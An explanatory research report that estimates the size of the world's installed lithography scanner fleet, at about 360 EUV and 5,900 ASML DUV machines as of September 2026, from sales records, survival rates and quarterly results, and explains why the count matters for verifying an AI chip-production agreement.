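# Size and geographic distribution of the world's installed lithography scanner fleet

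## What lithography scanners are and how a fleet is counted

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. Chip factories, called fabs, cannot work without scanners, and a wafer of advanced AI processors passes through them dozens of times. The Dutch company ASML makes most scanners, and Nikon and Canon in Japan and a few Chinese firms make the rest. Nobody keeps a public register of installed scanners, so any figure for the fleet is an estimate based on sales records, company reports, trade statistics and factory output. These estimates easily go wrong, partly because the machines differ widely and partly because "a machine" can mean several things in the records.

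### How a scanner prints a layer

The mask carries a pattern four times larger than the one printed on the chip, according to ASML's introduction to the technology. Optics shrink the image and focus it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, repeating this until the wafer is covered. In ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1060K*, a typical older-generation machine, each copy can fill a field of up to 26 by 33 mm. By area, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 82 such fields, though its round edge cuts into some of them.

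A scanner sweeps a strip of light across each field while the mask and wafer move. Its predecessor, the stepper, prints the whole field in one flash. People in the industry often use the two words loosely, and a fleet count has to include both kinds of machine because old ones stay in service for decades. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 family, which includes steppers, in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those machines are still running, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

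Printing is one step in the cycle that makes each layer of a chip. The fab deposits a material on the wafer, adds a light-sensitive coating (photoresist), exposes it in the scanner, and bakes and develops it. It then etches away whatever the resist leaves bare, sometimes implants ions, and strips off the remaining resist. ASML gives a general figure of 100 or more rounds of printing for a whole chip.

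Numbers for a specific process are a little lower. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, uses 81 masks in its 5 nm process, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, estimated about 75 from a TSMC conference paper. Each mask requires roughly one exposure, or pass of the wafer through a scanner. More than ten of these passes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the newest kind, and the rest use deep ultraviolet (DUV) or older machines.

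The EUV share is growing. *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, an investor presentation by ASML's finance chief (Dassen, 2024), gives an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer in 2025 and 5 per wafer of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Dassen expected 25 to 30 for logic and 7 to 10 for DRAM by 2030, counting one exposure on the newest "High NA" machines as two ordinary ones. But most layers of an advanced chip are coarse enough for older machines, which cost less to buy and maintain. A fab that makes AI processors therefore needs several classes of machine, and readers can infer little about what it can produce from a single total for "scanners".

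### Resolution and the classes of machine

What separates the classes is the smallest feature that each can print in one exposure. The rule is the Rayleigh criterion:

**CD = k1 × λ / NA**

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature size, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, from illumination angle to resist chemistry, and ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25. For a dense row of lines, CD is half the pitch, where pitch is the width of one line plus one gap.

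ArF immersion scanners, the most advanced class below EUV, have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so λ / NA is 143 nm and the resolution limit at k1 = 0.25 is about 36 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, the product page for one such machine, lists a resolution of 38 nm, which implies a k1 of 0.27 and leaves almost no room to improve the resolution of a single exposure.

The same sum for the other classes uses published figures for one representative machine each:

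- **i-line.** ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L* has a 365 nm lamp and an NA of 0.65. It prints 350 nm features as standard and 220 nm with special options, so k1 runs from 0.62 down to 0.39.
- **KrF.** ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:870* uses 248 nm light at an NA of up to 0.80 and reaches 110 nm, a k1 of 0.35.
- **Dry ArF.** ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* uses 193 nm light at an NA of 0.93. It reaches 65 nm in volume production (k1 of 0.31) and 57 nm with polarized light (0.27).
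- **EUV.** The wavelength is 13.5 nm and the NA 0.33. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nm, hence a k1 of 0.32.
- **High NA EUV.** The wavelength stays at 13.5 nm and the NA rises to 0.55. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 8 nm, a k1 of 0.33.

| Class | Wavelength | NA | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | Stated resolution | Typical use | Makers |
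|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 0.65 | 140 nm | 220 nm | Coarse layers, some steps in flash memory, packaging | ASML, Nikon, Canon, SMEE |
| KrF | 248 nm | 0.80 | 78 nm | 110 nm | Coarser wiring, the vertical links between layers, ion-implant layers | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 65 nm | Middling layers; finest layers of 65 nm-class chips | ASML, Nikon |
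| ArF immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm | Medium-fine layers of advanced chips; the finest with multipatterning | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | Finest layers of 7 nm-class and newer processors, and of advanced DRAM | ASML |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm | Development of processes at 2 nm and below | ASML |

Two advances stand out. The first was to put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35, whereas in air it cannot exceed 1, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. Compared with dry ArF, this cuts the feature size by 31% with the same light source. The second was EUV, whose wavelength is 14 times shorter than ArF's. Most materials absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine uses mirrors in a vacuum where a DUV machine uses lenses. No upgrade turns a DUV machine into an EUV machine, which makes them easier to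 count.

The list of makers is less settled for the least advanced scanners than for the most advanced. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in early 2023, in *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, that the Chinese maker SMEE had shipped working i-line machines but had no ArF machine ready for the main stages of chip production. ASML also has a weaker hold on older technologies. Dassen assumed that in 2030 ASML would take 100% of the EUV market, 90% of immersion and 65% of dry lithography. Those are shares of future spending in a financial model, and ASML's share of the machines already in fabs may be quite different, but they suggest how much an estimate based only on ASML's records would miss.

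### Multipatterning

The names of chip generations, such as "7 nm", do not give the actual dimensions of a chip's features. SemiAnalysis reports that the finest wiring has a pitch of 40 nm in TSMC's 7 nm process and 28 nm in its 5 nm process. An immersion machine with a resolution of 38 nm can print a pitch no finer than 76 nm in one exposure, which is nearly twice the pitch the 7 nm process requires.

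Fabs make patterns too fine for a single exposure by building one layer out of several simpler patterns, a practice called multipatterning. The most direct way is to print and etch every second line, then do the same for the lines in between. Triple patterning takes three rounds, which siliconmatter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* abbreviates as LE-LE-LE, for "litho, etch". Each round needs its own mask and its own pass through the scanner.

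In self-aligned patterning, the fab prints widely spaced lines, grows a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film remain in place of each line, so the pitch halves. Repeating the process halves the pitch again and is called self-aligned quadruple patterning.

To end up with a 28 nm pitch, the scanner has to print only a 112 nm pitch, or features of 56 nm. For an immersion machine, the resolution formula gives a required k1 of 56 × 1.35 / 193 = 0.39, comfortably above the limit. SemiAnalysis ran the same calculation for older scanner classes. It found that dry ArF could reach the 40 nm pitch of 7 nm chips at a k1 of 0.385, and that KrF could reach the 64 nm pitch of TSMC's 16 nm process at 0.41, even on a mid-range machine.

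This is established practice for immersion scanners. TSMC and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, have both made 7 nm-class chips without EUV. The case for dry ArF is much weaker, and SemiAnalysis names no fab that has done it. Besides resolving fine lines, a scanner must align each pattern with the ones beneath it, and this alignment (overlay) is poorer on older machines. ASML quotes a machine-to-machine overlay error of 5 nm for its dry XT:1460K and 2.5 nm for the immersion NXT:1980Fi. For a line 20 nm wide, those errors are a quarter and an eighth of the width.

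Multipatterning adds steps to chip production. Tom's Hardware put the count at up to 34 patterning steps for a 7 nm chip with DUV alone, against nine with EUV, a ratio of about 3.8. AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* reported a similar ratio, with one EUV step replacing four DUV steps in TSMC's 5 nm process. The ratio of scanner passes can differ, because many of the added steps in self-aligned patterning are deposition and etching, and the scanner is used once for the fine lines and again to cut them to length. The number of immersion scanners that one EUV scanner can replace therefore depends on the process recipe.

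More steps also slow production and create more chances for defects. Cost alone would probably not stop a determined government. SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the lithography cost for a 14 nm-class chip would make each wafer only about 19% more expensive.

### What counts as a machine

ASML's report for 2025 gives two sales totals for the year, 535 systems and 327 lithography systems. A footnote explains that the smaller total leaves out metrology and inspection systems, which measure printed wafers and look for defects. These account for the difference of 208 units, so treating the larger total as a count of scanners would overstate the year's sales by 64%. The smaller total is the right starting point, and it matches the breakdown by technology of 48 EUV machines and 279 DUV machines (including i-line).

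Some lithography machines don't print transistors. In 2025 ASML shipped its first XT:260, an i-line scanner for advanced packaging, which joins finished chips together. It belongs in the i-line total but doesn't add to a fab's capacity for making chips.

Counts also differ by the stage at which a machine is counted. A machine is *shipped* when it leaves the maker and *recognised* when the maker books the sale, which may happen in another quarter. It is *installed* once it stands in a fab or research site, running or not, and *operating* only when it exposes wafers. For the largest machines, these dates are far apart. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel says a High NA machine arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

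Press reports often confuse machines shipped with machines recognized in revenue. Tom's Hardware wrote that ASML "shipped" 48 EUV machines in 2025, but ASML describes the 48 as "recognized". The same article counts two High NA machines in that year's revenue. ASML lists four for 2025 and two for 2024, so its figure is preferable. All four went to customers' research facilities. They belong in the installed fleet, but ASML does not expect High NA machines to support volume production until 2027.

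Resales need separate treatment. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, ASML (2025) listed 66 new and 6 used lithography systems, after 67 new and 9 used in the quarter before. About a tenth of the machines sold in those six months had thus been sold at least once already. Adding up all sales over the years counts such machines twice. For the world total, the correct sum is

**installed fleet = new machines ever sold − machines scrapped or dismantled**

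and used sales drop out. For a single country they do not, because a used machine leaves one fleet and joins another. Some of these moves never appear in ASML's sales at all, since chipmakers also sell machines to each other. The subtraction for scrapped machines is small, at least for ASML: the company says that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

Finally, a machine can change after delivery. In 2025 ASML upgraded many EUV machines in customers' fabs to the specification of its latest standard model, and booked the income as service revenue. The upgrades raised output without adding machines, so a count by original model number slowly goes out of date.

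### Why the count matters for an AI agreement

Suppose that governments agreed to limit the production of AI chips and to declare the fabs that make them. Inspectors could watch the declared fabs. To judge what might happen elsewhere, they would need to know how many machines are unaccounted for, because those machines put a ceiling on hidden production:

**wafers per month ≤ machines × exposures per machine per month / exposures per wafer**

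The calculation applies to each class of scanner separately, and the scarcest class limits how many wafers can be finished. Dassen gives a figure of about 20 EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer, so twenty hidden EUV machines could finish only about as many wafers as one machine could expose once each in the same time. The precision of the count matters just as much, because if the world total is uncertain by twenty machines, inspectors cannot rule out that twenty are hidden.

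A count of EUV machines does not capture all the capacity for making advanced chips, because a fab without any could still use multipatterning to make 7 nm-class processors on immersion machines it bought for older chips. SemiAnalysis warned in 2023 that SMIC could reorganise its existing DUV machines in this way, and that Western governments did not know which processes those machines were running. It also noted that any such plan would depend on regular service and replacement parts from ASML, Nikon or Canon. Without them, a fleet repurposed in secret would lose capacity over time, though how quickly is hard to say.

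Several kinds of evidence can be used to count the fleet, and each measures something slightly different. Makers' accounts record recognised sales, usually by region and seldom by customer. Customs statistics record the number or value of machines crossing a border, including used ones. Chipmakers' announcements describe installed machines, but companies choose what to announce. Fab capacity, measured in wafers started per month, reflects the machines that are operating. Models of AI chip output can be used to estimate how many exposures the finished chips required. The evidence is best for EUV, because one listed company originally sold every machine. It is worst for i-line and KrF, because several makers have sold these machines over decades and many are resold.

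## Counting EUV machines from ASML's sales records

By the end of September 2026, ASML had sold about 380 EUV machines, of which about 360 were probably installed in fabs and research sites (plausible range 320 to 390). ASML has published yearly totals since chipmakers began buying EUV machines for production, so the difficulty is in counting the earliest and newest machines. Most of the earliest were prototypes that are probably no longer installed, and some of the newest may still be in crates.

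### Sales from the first prototypes to 2026

ASML delivered two "alpha demo tools" in 2006, one to the research centre imec in Leuven, Belgium, and one to a research site in Albany, New York. It delivered six pre-production machines, the NXE:3100 model, starting in 2010. The next two models, the NXE:3300B and NXE:3350B, were the first with the numerical aperture of 0.33 that standard EUV machines still have. ASML sold about a dozen of them before the end of 2016. That makes 20 early machines, give or take two or three.

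The count is exact for later years. ASML's annual reports for 2017 to 2023 give the number of EUV machines it recognised as sales each year, and its *Financial performance* does so for 2024 and 2025, listing High NA machines separately.

| Period | Standard EUV | High NA | All EUV | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2016 | about 20 | 0 | about 20 | 20 |
| 2017 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| 2018 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 49 |
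| 2019 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 75 |
| 2020 | 31 | 0 | 31 | 106 |
| 2021 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 148 |
| 2022 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 188 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 241 |
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | 44 | 285 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | 48 | 333 |
| Q1 2026 (estimate) | – | – | 14 (10–15) | 347 |
| Q2 2026 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 363 |
| Q3 2026 (estimate) | – | – | 17 (15–19) | 380 |

ASML has sold more than a third of all its EUV machines since the start of 2024, so a two-year-old estimate of the fleet is badly out of date.

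The yearly figures may count a few resold machines twice. ASML (2026) lists 27 used lithography systems among its 2025 sales but does not specify their technology. Chipmakers have been short of EUV capacity and had little reason to sell, so double counting probably adds no more than a handful of machines.

### Estimating the first and third quarters of 2026

ASML's 2026 press releases give the number of lithography systems sold each quarter but do not separate EUV from other types. ASML (2026) reported 67 new and 12 used systems for the first quarter. For the third quarter, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives 113 new and 8 used (*阿斯麦Q3利润49.6亿欧元大超预期，上调全年展望，订单排至2030年并正评估扩产*). Revenue helps narrow down how many of these were EUV, because an EUV machine costs about three times as much as an immersion machine and far more than any older type.

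The price per machine comes from two quarters in which the number of machines is known. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML recognised revenue of €3.8 billion from 16 EUV machines, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the results call. The average was €238 million. For the third quarter of 2025, the Hong Kong news service Finet (2025) counted nine machines for about €2.11 billion, or €234 million each. Each quarter included one High NA machine, which costs more than a standard one.

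For the first quarter, subtracting service and upgrades from total sales leaves €6.28 billion for systems. EUV's share of system sales was 38% in the third quarter of 2025 and 58% in the second quarter of 2026, which would give 10 and 15 machines respectively. The true number is probably nearer 15 because the second quarter of 2026 is the closer comparison, and the table uses 14.

Third-quarter system sales were €8.37 billion, according to 卜's *订单爆满、产能告急，ASML打脸空头* (2026), up €1.81 billion from €6.56 billion in the second quarter. Most of the increase came from immersion machines, whose sales rose by 17 units according to 中财网's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026). At the €76 million per machine that Finet estimated a year earlier, those 17 cost €1.29 billion. The remaining €0.52 billion would cover at most two extra EUV machines, and some of it must have come from the other 13 machines by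 which total unit sales rose. The best fit is therefore 17 EUV machines, one more than in the second quarter. The range of 15 to 19 allows for changes in price and for a different number of High NA machines.

ASML's full-year forecast provides a check on the count. In October 2026, Dassen said in the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that EUV revenue would grow by more than 45% in 2026. If the average price stayed the same, that would mean about 70 machines, up from 48 in 2025. The first three quarters account for about 47 of them, leaving 23 for the fourth. At the usual price, those 23 would bring in about half of the €11 billion in system sales that ASML's guidance implies for that quarter, which is a plausible share. The check is rough because a higher average price would mean fewer machines for the same revenue.

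### High NA machines

ASML's sales for 2025 include four High NA machines. One was sold in the third quarter, as ASML (2025) noted in its results video, and two in the fourth, so the other was sold in the first half of the year. One more in the second quarter of 2026 brings the confirmed total to seven. The first and third quarters of 2026 may have added a few more. If ASML sells about 70 EUV machines in 2026 and 65 are standard ones, about five would be High NA, and the total by September would be near ten.

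ASML has shipped more High NA machines than its sales records show. It sent the first one to Intel in December 2023 but recognised no High NA sale until 2024. According to a summary of the October 2025 results call in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), High NA revenue will be uneven from quarter to quarter, and larger shipments will not begin until 2028.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the October 2026 transcript that Intel was already using High NA machines in high-volume manufacturing, earlier than the 2027 date ASML had given. Samsung plans to start doing so in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. High NA machines currently make up about 3% of the EUV fleet, so including them in an estimate hardly changes the total.

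### From machines sold to machines standing

Three corrections separate the 380 machines sold from the installed fleet.

All three estimates below leave out the two alpha tools and the six NXE:3100s, which were too slow for production and which later models have replaced even in research. It is less clear how many of the dozen or so NXE:3300B and NXE:3350B machines are still installed. They have the same NA as current models and remain useful for development work, but they are also an obvious source of spare parts. The central estimate assumes that half survive.

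Losses among EUV machines sold since 2017 should be small. ASML's 30-year survival rate of about 95% implies a loss of about 5% across machines of all ages. No EUV machine in this group is older than ten years, and most are less than five, so 5%, or 18 machines, is an upper limit. The central estimate is a loss of four machines.

Sales records can overcount or undercount installed machines, depending on when ASML recognises a sale. A machine recognised as sold when it leaves the factory may then spend months in crates or partly assembled. But ASML has at times shipped EUV machines before finishing its factory tests, to deliver them sooner, and recognised the sale only after the customer accepted the machine on site. In 2022 it shipped 54 EUV machines but recognised sales of only 40. The other 14 were at customers' sites or on their way there but were not included in that year's sales, which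 is why the table shows a dip in 2022 and a jump in 2023.

The gap now seems much smaller. Fouquet said the 65 or so machines ASML expects to ship in 2026 would be over 50% more than in 2025, which puts 2025 shipments at no more than about 43. ASML recognised sales of 44 standard machines that year. The comparison is rough because "about 65" is a round figure, but it gives no sign of a large stock of machines shipped and not yet recognised. The central estimate therefore makes no correction for timing. The low estimate assumes that a full quarter's sales are not yet in place, and the high estimate assumes the same gap as in 2022.

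| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold from 2017 to September 2026 | 354 | 360 | 363 |
| Survivors from before 2017 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Later machines retired or stripped | −18 | −4 | 0 |
| Timing of sale and installation | −16 | 0 | +14 |
| **Installed EUV fleet** | **320** | **362** | **389** |

The true number would reach the low or high figure only if every error ran in the same direction, which is unlikely. It is probably within 20 machines of the central figure. Most of the uncertainty is about what happened to machines after they were sold, and the two missing quarters account for fewer than ten machines.

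The three figures exclude machines that ASML keeps for its own development, such as the High NA machine it shares with imec at its Veldhoven headquarters. They also exclude the EUV prototype that a Chinese team has built without ASML.

### What ASML plans to build

In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating a further 30% for 2028. The first increase would bring annual capacity to about 85 machines, a figure Bloomberg also reported, and the second to about 110. By October the company had concluded that these increases would not meet demand, and Fouquet said it was looking for ways to expand further, "especially in 2028 and beyond".

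| Date | Machines added | Fleet | Status of the added machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | – | about 360 | Delivered |
| End of 2026 | 23 | about 385 | Implied by ASML's guidance for the year |
| End of 2027 | 85 | about 470 | Planned capacity |
| End of 2028 | 110 | about 580 | Capacity under study |

These sums ignore retirements and, from 2027, High NA machines. Both numbers are small and partly offset each other. If ASML then held its output at 110 machines a year, the fleet would reach about 800 by the end of 2030. If output stayed at 85 from 2027, the fleet would reach about 725.

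ASML's capacity plans are a weak guide to its deliveries. At its investor day in November 2022, the company said it aimed to be able to build 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It sold 44 in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. Demand looks firmer now, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. But Nordqvist (2026) notes in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that these inquiries are not completed sales, and customers can still change their forecasts before delivery.

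Machine counts will also understate the growth in capacity. ASML's current model exposes 230 wafers an hour. Its successor, the NXE:3800F, is due in small quantities in 2027 and should expose 260, or 13% more. If all 110 machines in 2028 were the new model, they would process as many wafers as 124 current ones. Upgrades to machines already in fabs also add capacity, and demand for them was the main reason ASML's service and upgrade revenue in the third quarter of 2026 beat its forecast by €400 million.

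### Why other published totals are lower

The running total of EUV machines worldwide was 188 at the end of 2022 and passed 200 within a few months. The fleet has nearly doubled since then, but descriptions of the industry still often put it at "about 200", apparently because writers keep repeating the old figure.

In March 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated the fleet at 250 to 300 machines while working out how much AI computing power it could support. He expected about 700 machines by 2030. The method used here gives about 330 for the end of March 2026, with a low figure of about 290, so only the top of his range is compatible with the sales record.

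At least two ways of counting give a figure within Patel's range. Counting sales to the end of 2024, without the early machines, gives 265. Counting only sales from 2020 to March 2026, on the grounds that older machines are slower and matter less for advanced chips, gives 272. Patel was giving a spoken estimate in round numbers and may have used neither method.

Patel's forecast of 700 machines by 2030 fits the record better than his starting figure of 250–300 does. His figures require adding 400 to 450 machines. ASML's guidance and plans imply that it will add about 395 between April 2026 and the end of 2030 if output stays at 85 a year from 2027, and about 470 if the 2028 expansion goes ahead. From the higher starting figure of 330, that growth would bring the total to between 725 and 800. "By 2030" could also mean the start of that year, in which case the faster plan gives about 690, close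 to Patel's 700.

### Location and running state

ASML's sales records are a good source for the worldwide total of EUV machines at a given date, but they are much less useful for locating a particular machine. ASML publishes no table of EUV units by country or customer, so identifying who holds the machines requires the chipmakers' own disclosures. ASML's accounts also record only the sale, so they don't change if a chipmaker later moves a machine to another fab, stores it or dismantles it.

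The accounts also do not show whether a machine is running. ASML attributed part of its growth in service revenue in 2025 to "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers", which confirms that use varies, but it gave no figure. The count of 360 machines is therefore an upper limit on the number exposing wafers on any given day.

The public count could still be off by about 20 machines in either direction, which matters for an AI agreement. ASML installs and services these machines itself, so it must know where nearly all of them are. Access to its service records would probably reduce this uncertainty more than any refinement of the public count.

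## Counting ASML's DUV machines from sales and survival

About 5,900 of ASML's DUV machines, including i-line, were probably in fabs at the end of September 2026 (plausible range 5,400 to 6,600). About 1,550 of them were ArF immersion machines. As with EUV, the estimate is sales minus losses, but the evidence for both sales and losses is weaker. ASML has sold these machines since the 1980s, many have had two or three owners, and outsiders cannot see which ones those owners have scrapped. The estimate excludes machines from Nikon, Canon and Chinese makers.

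### Sales by class

ASML's *Annual Report 2022* splits sales by class for 2020 to 2022, and its latest annual report (ASML, 2025) does so for 2023 to 2025. For 2011 to 2013, the *Annual Report 2013* gives only the number of immersion machines and the total, so the table has no separate figures for the older classes in those years.

| Period | ArF immersion | Dry ArF | KrF | i-line | All DUV | Used machines included |
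|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 101 | – | – | – | 219 | about 27 |
| 2012 | 72 | – | – | – | 169 | 24 |
| 2013 | 77 | – | – | – | 156 | 15 |
| 2014–2018 (estimate) | 375 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | about 75 | – | – | – | 203 | – |
| 2020 | 68 | 22 | 103 | 34 | 227 | – |
| 2021 | 81 | 22 | 131 | 33 | 267 | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 28 | 151 | 45 | 305 | – |
| 2023 | 125 | 32 | 184 | 55 | 396 | 28 |
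| 2024 | 129 | 28 | 152 | 65 | 374 | 38 |
| 2025 | 131 | 16 | 78 | 54 | 279 | 27 |
| Q1 2026 (estimate) | 30 | 5 | 24 | 6 | 65 | 12 |
| Q2 2026 | 23 | 8 | 35 | 9 | 75 | – |
| Q3 2026 (estimate) | 40 | 10 | 43 | 11 | 104 | 8 |

The immersion figure for 2014 to 2019 is 75 a year, the average of the two years before that gap and the two years after it. The DUV total for 2019 is the 229 lithography systems ASML reported, minus 26 EUV machines. The number of used machines in 2011 is calculated from the average prices ASML gave for new, used and all systems.

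For the first quarter of 2026, the revenue left after EUV and metrology would pay for about 30 immersion machines and 35 older ones at 2025 prices. The immersion count depends on the estimate of 14 EUV machines for that quarter. If the true number was 10, the immersion count would be about 43. Immersion sales were 17 machines higher in the third quarter than in the second. For both estimated quarters, the table divides the older machines among classes in the same proportions as in the second quarter.

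Immersion sales jumped in 2023, when Chinese fabs were buying heavily, and have stayed near 130 a year since. KrF sales fell from 184 to 78 between 2023 and 2025, though they have recovered in 2026. Revenue would be a misleading measure of these changes because prices differ so much between classes. In 2025 the average immersion machine cost €79 million, against €27 million for dry ArF, €13 million for KrF and €6 million for i-line. Immersion machines made up 47% of DUV units sold that year and 86% of DUV revenue.

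### Why used machines come out of the sum

*Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021), an article on ASML's website, describes one machine that has had three owners. ASML sold it to the memory maker Micron in the 1990s as a PAS 5500/200, an i-line stepper. About 15 years later, an investment bank sold it to a second chipmaker on Micron's behalf. ASML eventually refurbished it, upgraded it to a newer model and sold it to a technology company making chips for virtual reality. ASML's accounts include its own two sales of this machine but not the resale between them, so adding up ASML's sales would count the machine twice.

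Leaving out used machines lowers ASML's 2025 total from 327 to 300. The correction is modest in any one year, but it accumulates, and including used machines would inflate the DUV fleet by about a tenth. ASML had refurbished and resold "well over 540" machines by the end of 2022. It sold another 93 used machines in the next three years, for a total of at least 633, which agrees with the "over 600" it reports for the end of 2025.

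The class of the used machines is harder to determine. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, also on ASML's website, put the usual number of used machines at about 30 a year, 20 to 25 of them from the PAS family. All the machines refurbished up to then were DUV. Prices suggest the mix has changed. The average used machine sold for about €7 million in 2012 and 2013 and for €21 million in 2025, more than a new KrF machine. Some of the recent ones were probably immersion machines, which ASML began to refurbish in 2021.

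The estimates below exclude about 210 used machines from sales since 2020, 30 of them immersion. The total includes an assumed 30 used machines a year for 2020 to 2022 and ten for the second quarter of 2026.

Refurbishment can also change a machine's class. Hofman notes that ASML sometimes converts a PAS 5500 to a different wavelength, so a machine sold as i-line may now run as KrF. Only about 600 machines have been refurbished in total, so the effect on the class counts is small.

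### ASML's evidence on survival

In 2023 Powers put the survival rate of the PAS 5500 series at 95%, the same rate ASML reports for all its systems. About 1,800 machines survived, which implies that ASML built about 1,900. In 2021 Hofman quoted an ASML sales manager who put the survival rate at "more than 90%".

The PAS 5500's survival rate is oddly identical to that of ASML's machines overall, even though newer families should have lost fewer machines and raised the overall rate. The TWINSCAN AT, an early 300 mm family, may have lowered it. Only about 200 of these still operate, and ASML takes parts from decommissioned ones to keep the rest running. Alternatively, Powers may have simply applied the company-wide percentage to the PAS 5500. The figure of 1,800 matters more for a fleet count. ASML gave it in its reports for both 2022 and 2025, though the number is so round that several dozen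 machines could have been lost without changing it.

The company-wide 95% is partly an assumption. ASML cannot observe machines it no longer services, so it assumes that 33% of them still run. The size of this group follows from the published figures. If *u* is the share of machines that ASML no longer services, then

**1 − 0.67u = 0.95, so u = 7.5%**

ASML therefore services about 92.5% of the machines, and the assumption about the unserviced ones adds only 2.5 percentage points to the active share. That share would be 92.5% if none of the unserviced machines were running and 100% if all of them were, so an error in the assumption would have little effect on the total.

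The meaning of "active" is a bigger problem, for two reasons.

- **Idle machines.** ASML describes buying back "systems that are not operational in the field", so some machines at customers' sites are standing still. Neither annual report explains how long a machine can be idle before it stops counting as active. This could distort a count of running machines, though not of the installed fleet.
- **Recycled machines.** The share that Hofman reports includes machines that survive as "the recycled heart of a new system". Since 2009, ASML has built every "new" PAS 5500 around the core of an old one. If the accounts list some of these as new sales, a sum of sales would count the same core twice.

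ASML also has a reason to prefer a high survival rate, which was one of its sustainability measures, with a target of more than 95% by 2025. It reported 94% for 2021 and 95% for 2022, and the rate was still 95% in 2025, so it does not look adjusted to meet the target. ASML's marketing page for refurbished systems claims, less precisely, that "almost every single" system it has sold is still in use at a customer's fab.

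Older evidence also supports the 95% figure. In a company history, ASML (2004) wrote that most of the 90 PAS 2500/10 steppers it had built were still being used in production 18 years after the model's introduction. Resale helps keep machines in use. According to Hofman, a leading chipmaker typically uses a new machine for 10 to 15 years and then sells it to a maker of simpler chips, such as motion sensors.

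ASML redesigns or salvages parts that suppliers have stopped making, and now guarantees service for the PAS 5500 until at least 2035. The 95% figure is for a fleet that has this support.

ASML expects to stop publishing the survival rate, so the figure for the end of 2025 may be the last.

### The survival model

The fleet is the sum, over all years, of the new machines sold in a year times the share of them still in use:

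**fleet = Σ N(y) × (1 − r)^(2026 − y)**

N(y) is the number of new machines sold in year y, and r is the share of machines lost each year. If ASML had sold the same number of machines every year for 30 years, a loss of 0.35% a year would leave 95% of them. The high-survival case uses this loss rate, rounded up to 0.4%. The low-survival case uses a deliberately pessimistic 1%, which would leave only 86%, well below the share ASML still services.

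For immersion, the main gap in the data is sales before 2011. ASML began selling immersion machines in the mid-2000s, and the model assumes that it had sold 275 by the end of 2010, with a range of 200 to 350. It sold another 700 from 2011 to 2019 and has sold about 680 since. The machines in these three groups average about 18, 11 and 3 years old. In the high case, 256, 670 and 670 survive, or about 1,600 in total. In the low case, the total is about 1,510. Uncertainty about early sales widens the range to 1,450–1,670.

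Machines in the older classes have to be counted less directly, because most of them date from before 2011. ASML published a chart of all the systems it had sold since 1987, divided into installed and retired. The chart's scale ends at 6,000. According to Powers, more than 5,000 of the systems were working in fabs at the end of 2022. If 95% of all machines survive, ASML must have sold at least 5,260 by then. The midpoint between 5,260 and 6,000 is 5,630.

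Subtracting 188 EUV machines, about 710 new DUV machines sold from 2020 to 2022, and 975 earlier immersion machines leaves about 3,750 dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines sold before 2020.

Two sources give a rough guide to how these machines divide among dry ArF, KrF and i-line. In sales from 2020 to 2022, the shares were 13%, 68% and 20%, but i-line probably had a larger share in the 1990s. ASML still offers eight refurbished PAS 5500 models, of which one is dry ArF, four are KrF and three are i-line (13%, 50% and 38%). Counting models is a poor substitute for counting machines, but the list does reflect the older product range. The fleet model assumes shares between the two (13%, 59% and 28%) and an average age of 20 years.

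| Class | New machines sold to September 2026 | Still in use, low survival | Still in use, high survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | 1,650 | 1,510 | 1,600 |
| Dry ArF | 640 | 550 | 600 |
| KrF | 2,990 | 2,570 | 2,810 |
| i-line | 1,320 | 1,120 | 1,240 |
| **All DUV** | **6,600** | **5,750** | **6,250** |

The KrF and i-line estimates depend more on how early sales are divided than on the survival rate. Using each guide in turn gives 2,300 to 3,100 KrF machines and 900 to 1,600 i-line machines. Errors in the division offset each other, so the total is more reliable than either figure. The total depends mainly on how many machines ASML had sold by the end of 2022. Using 5,260 or 6,000 for that number instead of the midpoint widens the range for the whole DUV fleet to 5,400 to 6,600.

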